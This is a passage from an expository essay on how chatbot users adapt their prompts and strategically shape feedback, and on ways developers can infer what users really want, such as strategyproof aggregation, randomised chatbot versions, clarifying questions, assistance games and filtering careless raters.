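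This is a worst case, and when raters mostly agree, a strategyproof method may lose very little. The researchers also propose a way around the theorem. If the developer can adjust each quality of the answers separately, it can estimate how much each rater values each quality, then use the median across raters. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method picks the policy that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. Raters can still gain a little from lying, because estimation errors can affect the median. But the proven limit on that gain roughly halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

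The features of real answers often can't be adjusted separately, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The guarantee also relies on the median taste being close to the average. If 51 raters slightly like emojis and 49 strongly dislike them, the median taste is in favour of emojis even though the average is against them.

The median can also fail if raters want something other than a good model. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that raters want influence for its own sake. Under a median rule, each rater tries to be the one whose answer the system uses, and they all end up reporting the same arbitrary number. Hao and Duan instead reduce a rater's weight whenever her prediction differs from what customers turn out to prefer. She then does best by reporting what she really believes, because that minimizes her expected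 squared error. But a rater with unusual tastes loses influence by being honest about them, even if thousands of users share those tastes.

A model can be steered even when all its raters are honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) shifted what models learned from truthful judgments just by choosing who judged which item.

### Do ordinary users steer?

One objection is that ordinary users neither know nor care how a chatbot learns, and there is good evidence that they don't know. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites research in which most users wrongly assumed that what they told a chatbot stayed within one conversation, and audits suggesting that chatbots save most memories without the user noticing at the time. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people thought memory was part of the model's training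 data, and others said they didn't understand it.

Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development with ChatGPT, knew more. Of the 20, 15 knew that information could carry over between conversations, and 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Some people in the privacy study also withheld or disguised information. They did this to protect themselves, not to train the chatbot, but it still learns from an edited version of what they would have said.

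People seem to care what they teach an AI once they know they are training it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a small sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of their university. People who thought their choices would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything. Steering can evidently become a habit, and people may do it without expecting to benefit.

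None of these studies measures how many chatbot users steer, and the share is probably small when ratings are pooled across users. But those few users can still supply much of the feedback. Suppose 100,000 people each receive ten answers. Of these, 100 steer and rate all ten, while the rest rate one answer in a thousand, about as often as users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts. The steering users then give 1,000 ratings and the ordinary users give 999, so a developer who trains on the average rating gives slightly more weight to 0.1% of users than to everyone else combined.

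## Ways to learn what users want when they adapt

A log doesn't show how a user would have worded her request if the chatbot had behaved differently. To find this out, a developer has to collect other evidence or change how the chatbot responds.

### Plain prompts and replays

Plain prompts are easiest to find among people who have just started using the chatbot. In the word-length example, all the correction in retraining comes from the 20 percent of users who ask plainly. The developer can speed up the correction by giving newcomers more weight. If each newcomer's request counts 16 times, adapted users make up only 20 percent of the weighted data, and the factor falls from 1.5 to 1.1 after one retraining and 1.02 after two. Without the weights, the factor takes ten retrainings to reach 1.05.

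But newcomers aren't a random sample of users. In the Copilot logs, heavy users wrote differently from light users even in their first conversations. Some newcomers also bring habits from elsewhere. If a quarter of them divide by 1.5 because they learned to with another chatbot, the factor settles at 1.125, however much weight the developer gives newcomers.

The developer can also recruit people who have never used the chatbot and give them a goal, so the developer knows the intent behind each prompt. The instructions mustn't supply the wording, since someone told to get a 300-word summary will type "300 words". The DALL-E experiment avoided this by using pictures as goals. The developer of a chatbot could show people a finished summary and ask them to get one like it for another article. Recruiting people costs money, and the goals cover only the needs the developer thought of.

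Replaying old prompts on a new model shows how much of the old model's success depended on adaptation, as it did with DALL-E. But a low score doesn't prove that the new model is worse. If the new model keeps to the length a prompt asks for, requests adapted to the old model will fail in the replay, even though their senders would soon learn to ask for what they want. To check for this, the developer has to score newcomers' prompts separately.

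Scoring a replay also requires knowing what the user wanted, which an annotator can only guess from the prompt. The developer would have to ask the original users or rely on requests where the user edited the answer to the right length. A replay can't include requests that people never sent.

### Varying the chatbot at random

To get requests again from people who have given up on a task, the developer can give some randomly chosen users a version of the chatbot that handles the task differently. Each person should keep the same version for several weeks, because users can't learn how a chatbot behaves if it changes with every answer.

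Random assignment also reveals how much people adapt. If a is the share of users who have adapted and k the factor by which the chatbot multiplies lengths, then

average request = average length wanted × (1 − a + a/k)

Suppose users ask for 220 words on average in the group whose chatbot overshoots by half, and 300 in the group whose chatbot keeps to the stated length. In the second group k is 1, so the bracket is 1 and people want 300 words on average. People in the first group want the same, so their bracket must be 220/300, which makes a equal to 0.8. The developer has learned both a and the average length people want without asking anyone, provided that the second group has had time to adjust.

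The main drawback is that people who had adapted must adjust again. Suppose the developer gives the literal version to 10,000 people with the same mix as in the earlier example, where 64 percent had adapted and 12 percent had stopped asking for summaries. If a tenth of those who had stopped try again, the developer hears from 120 more people, but the 6,400 who had adapted get summaries a third too short until they notice.

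The developer could spare them by including only people who have stopped asking, and by telling those people about the change. But announcements also affect behaviour, as the music-player experiment showed.

### Asking the user

A chatbot can also ask people what they want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, work out when a question is worth the trouble. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences. The chatbot asks about k of them and guesses the rest. If it gets B of its guesses wrong, the user's benefit is

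n − k − B

so answering a question costs her as much as one wrong guess.

Asking questions can still be worthwhile because a user's preferences are correlated. Suppose a traveller faces ten choices between a cheap option and an expensive one. Half of all travellers are thrifty and half like luxury, but each goes against her group's preference on any given choice with probability p. If the chatbot asks nothing, it gets five choices right on average, for a benefit of 5. If it asks about one choice, it can guess that the other nine match her answer, and the benefit is 9 − 18p(1 − p), which is about 7.4 if p is 0.1 but only 4.7 if p is 0.4. In this example, a question is worthwhile when p is below one third.

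Now suppose 90 percent of travellers like luxury and p is 0.1. The chatbot achieves the highest average benefit, 8.2, by asking nothing and planning a luxury trip for everyone. Luxury travellers get nine of their ten choices, and thrifty ones get one. Asking would help the thrifty travellers, but they are too few to affect the average much.

Park and colleagues therefore also consider developers who give more weight to the worst-off users. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where the task was to work out each person's top two. Each question asked counted as much as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit. The best number rose to nine when the worst-off users got much more weight, and to all ten when they got still more.

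More concern for equality doesn't always justify more questions, though. When a question is as bad for the user as a wrong guess, asking everything gives every user zero benefit, and in the theoretical model the best number of questions eventually falls back to zero as concern for equality grows. Park and colleagues also assume that the chatbot knows how common each preference is and that questions bother everyone equally.

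People seem to welcome questions when the chatbot has reason to be unsure. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared replies across 500 dialogues. When the user had clearly stated a preference, they favoured replies that acted on it 90 percent of the time. When the evidence was ambiguous, they favoured replies that acted on it only 8.5 percent of the time, and replies that asked some kind of question 55 percent of the time. Most of the remaining choices were replies that offered several options.

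A chatbot can save users a lot of work on their prompts by asking what they want, but users can adapt their answers too. If it asks how many words a summary should have, a user who knows that it overshoots will give a lower number than she wants. It would do better to show her a short and a long summary and ask which she prefers, because her choice between finished texts doesn't depend on how the chatbot interprets word counts.

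### Inferring intent from adapted behaviour

A developer can try to learn from adapted behaviour instead of avoiding it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The machine therefore does well only if it learns what she wants, and she has a reason to help it learn.

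In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better overall by choosing items that show the robot what she values than by choosing the two she values most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

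Until recently, researchers could solve such games only for a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant plans ahead using a neural network's predictions of what the person will do and which blocks belong in the house. It reduced a simulated builder's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 percent. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

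*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) goes further in treating actions as deliberate signals. It solves the game exactly for problems where a single step can establish what the person wants.

These methods require a good model of how people behave. In Minecraft, the researchers had a collection of finished houses to use as goals and could record people building towards them, but a chatbot developer has no such record of what users meant.

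Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens if the machine is wrong about whether the person is teaching it. A literal person just pursues her goal, and a literal robot interprets her actions on that assumption. A pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is doing so. They prove that the four pairings always rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

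1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person, so the literal robot can't do better with her. By assumption, a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. And the literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with her. A robot therefore never does better by wrongly assuming that a person is teaching than by wrongly assuming that she isn't.

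Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. Some had played only for their own points, and others knew that a learner would see their moves. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, it did worse when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they weren't. The literal robot, which assumed no teaching, did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

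One reason is that not everyone taught the way the model assumed. The literal model described 30 percent of the people trying to teach better than the pedagogic one. But in simulations this explained only part of the robot's errors, and a more accurate model of the teachers didn't help the robot. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting people's actions and still be worse for inferring their goals. So a developer who chooses a model of users by how well it predicts their prompts could end up with one that is worse for inferring what they want.

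The theorem assumes that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal machine as a plain person does. Someone who still divides the length she wants by 1.5 does worse, because she adapted to a chatbot that wasn't literal. So the theorem doesn't show that a chatbot should take every request literally. Whether it should take a request for 200 words literally depends on how many of the people who send it have adapted.

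### Committing to a weaker reaction

When users gain by exaggerating, a developer can reduce the exaggeration by reacting to it less. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* why this can help, even though the developer then uses the data less than seems best.

Take a company that decides how much computation to spend on a question from how hard the user says it is. Let d be the true difficulty, g the user's readiness to exaggerate, and w the strength of the company's reaction. She states a difficulty of d + wg, and the company spends w times that plus a constant. If d and g are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error with the best constant is

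(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term comes from the company underreacting to real difficulty, and the second from it reacting to exaggeration. Frankel and Kartik instead divide the same total into the error that remains when the company makes the best use of the data and the extra error from using the data in any other way.

| What the company does | w | Error after best use of the data | Extra error | Total |
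|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what users say | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commits to the best reaction | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Expects no exaggeration | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When a company ignores what users say, they are honest because they gain nothing by exaggerating. If the company then trusts them fully, they exaggerate, and it does no better than when it ignored them. The same can happen with plain prompts. Newcomers' claims that a question is hard may be quite reliable, but only until the company starts rewarding such claims.

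If this company kept retraining, it would end up with a reaction of 0.68, the equivalent of a stable model. Committing to 0.59 instead reduces the error by about 9 percent and exaggeration by 13 percent. Users also save some effort, which Frankel and Kartik don't count.

The commitment is hard to keep. With the reaction at 0.59, a reaction of 0.74 will fit the company's own data better, and any automatic retraining will move towards 0.74. A competitor that uses the data fully may also do better for a while.

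The method suits cases where users and developers may want different things, such as when a user asks the chatbot to "think hard" or claims to be a nurse. It helps little with the length of a summary, because the user and the developer want the same result. If the chatbot reacted less to stated lengths, users would have another quirk to learn.

### Filtering users' comparisons

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Unlike a hired annotator, the user knows what she wanted, but she may click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find the careless users. The developer generates the two answers with different models, one of which is generally better. If attentive users prefer the better model's answer 90 percent of the time and careless ones choose at random, picking it 50 percent of the time, then someone who picks it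 70 percent of the time is about halfway between the two groups. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from her choices, and the developer drops the least attentive users.

Cai and Li ran their main tests with 400 simulated users, who made 50 comparisons each, and trained a model on the choices of the most attentive 80 percent. Its answers beat the original model's 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 58 to 67 percent without filtering. Filtering made no difference when both answers in a comparison came from the same model, because careful choices were then indistinguishable from random ones.

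The method mostly assumes that the better model is equally likely to win with every user, which isn't true when users adapt. Suppose the developer compares its old chatbot, which writes 50% more than users ask for, with a new one that writes the length requested, and experts who take the prompts at face value judge the new one better. A user who wants 300 words and has learned to ask for 200 will keep choosing the old one. The algorithm will class her as careless and discard her choices, even though she is paying attention. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, but neither would help if adapted requests look the same as plain ones.

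In this case the filter would leave mainly newcomers, whose plain prompts are useful for retraining, but the developer would throw out most of its evidence about existing users without knowing why. The filter also doesn't address attentive people who misreport their preferences. Strategyproof preference training is a better approach for them.

### Letting users choose among models

Users who can compare several chatbots may get good service even if no developer shares their goals. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), this should happen when the user's values are approximately equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the developers' values, with no negative weights.

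Suppose two drug companies each offer a medical chatbot. Each company cares about the patient's health but also gains 1 point if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Averaging the two companies' values gives the patient's health plus half a point, whichever drug the doctor picks. Because the half point is the same for both drugs, the average ranks them by the patient's health alone, as the doctor does. If both companies wanted to sell the same drug, no weighted average would cancel the bias.

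In one version of the model, developers release their chatbots and the user then picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium she does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned chatbot, losing at most twice the error in the approximation. If she did worse, any developer could win her over by offering the ideal chatbot, but in an equilibrium no developer gains by doing so. The weighted sum of the developers' gains from this change is nearly the same as her own gain, so she can't gain much either.

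In one test of the condition, a language model rated 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt, each standing in for an imperfectly aligned chatbot. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single chatbot. In a similar test against people's film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. A simple average did worse than the best single chatbot on the films, so the weights matter. The "user" in the ethics test was also a language model, but combinations of nine models matched real people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did.

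They also simulated small games with up to six competing developers, and the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. None of this tests how real companies compete, and the condition fails if every company gains from, say, longer conversations.

Adaptation also weakens the argument because habits learned from one chatbot make it harder to switch to another. The theorem assumes that the user gets the most out of each chatbot before she chooses. But suppose she wants a 300-word summary and has learned to ask for 200 words because her usual chatbot writes too much. A rival that follows the request literally will give her a summary 100 words too short, and she may conclude that the rival is worse.

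The result also depends on whether developers can tailor their chatbots to each user. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), competition serves every user well under a similar condition if they can. If each developer must offer everyone the same chatbot, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which the chatbots tell users almost nothing useful. A developer may withhold information that would help one user because it dislikes how another would use it.

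### Does better inference make adaptation unnecessary?

If chatbots could work out what people meant, users would have less need for workarounds. The Minecraft assistant shows that a machine can infer detailed goals from a few actions. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for chat. Its method compares a model's internal activity during its first answer with its activity after the user has asked for changes. It averages the difference over many of that user's conversations, then adds the average to the model's activity when the user asks something new.

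In a test with 40 simulated users and two Qwen3 models, this method raised ratings on new topics by about 240 to 250 Elo points, which means winning about 80 percent of direct comparisons. Language models played the users, based on LinkedIn profiles, and another language model judged the answers, so real users may benefit less. The method also relies on people asking for changes, which most users of a failing chatbot don't do.

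Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, in simulated conversations where a user's preferences were clear, uncertain or had changed. The models gave responses that people find acceptable 83.1 percent of the time when the preference was clear, 36.9 percent when it was uncertain and 47.9 percent when it had changed. Usually they kept acting on the old preference. Yet when they could choose from four written replies, they picked an acceptable one more than 80 percent of the time in all three situations. Prompting didn't reliably fix the problem, but targeted training reduced it, so newer models may well do better.

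Acting on old preferences is particularly risky with users who have adapted. Suppose a chatbot has learned that one user writes "200 words" when she wants 300. It will get the length wrong if she ever does want 200, or if she starts asking for the length she wants after learning that it now takes other people's numbers literally.

Better inference of what users want also changes what they write. If a chatbot reliably guesses that a user wants 300 words, she will stop mentioning length. That saves her effort, and she no longer has to misstate what she wants. But her shorter prompt is still adapted to that chatbot, and the developer can't tell from it when her taste changes unless she complains.
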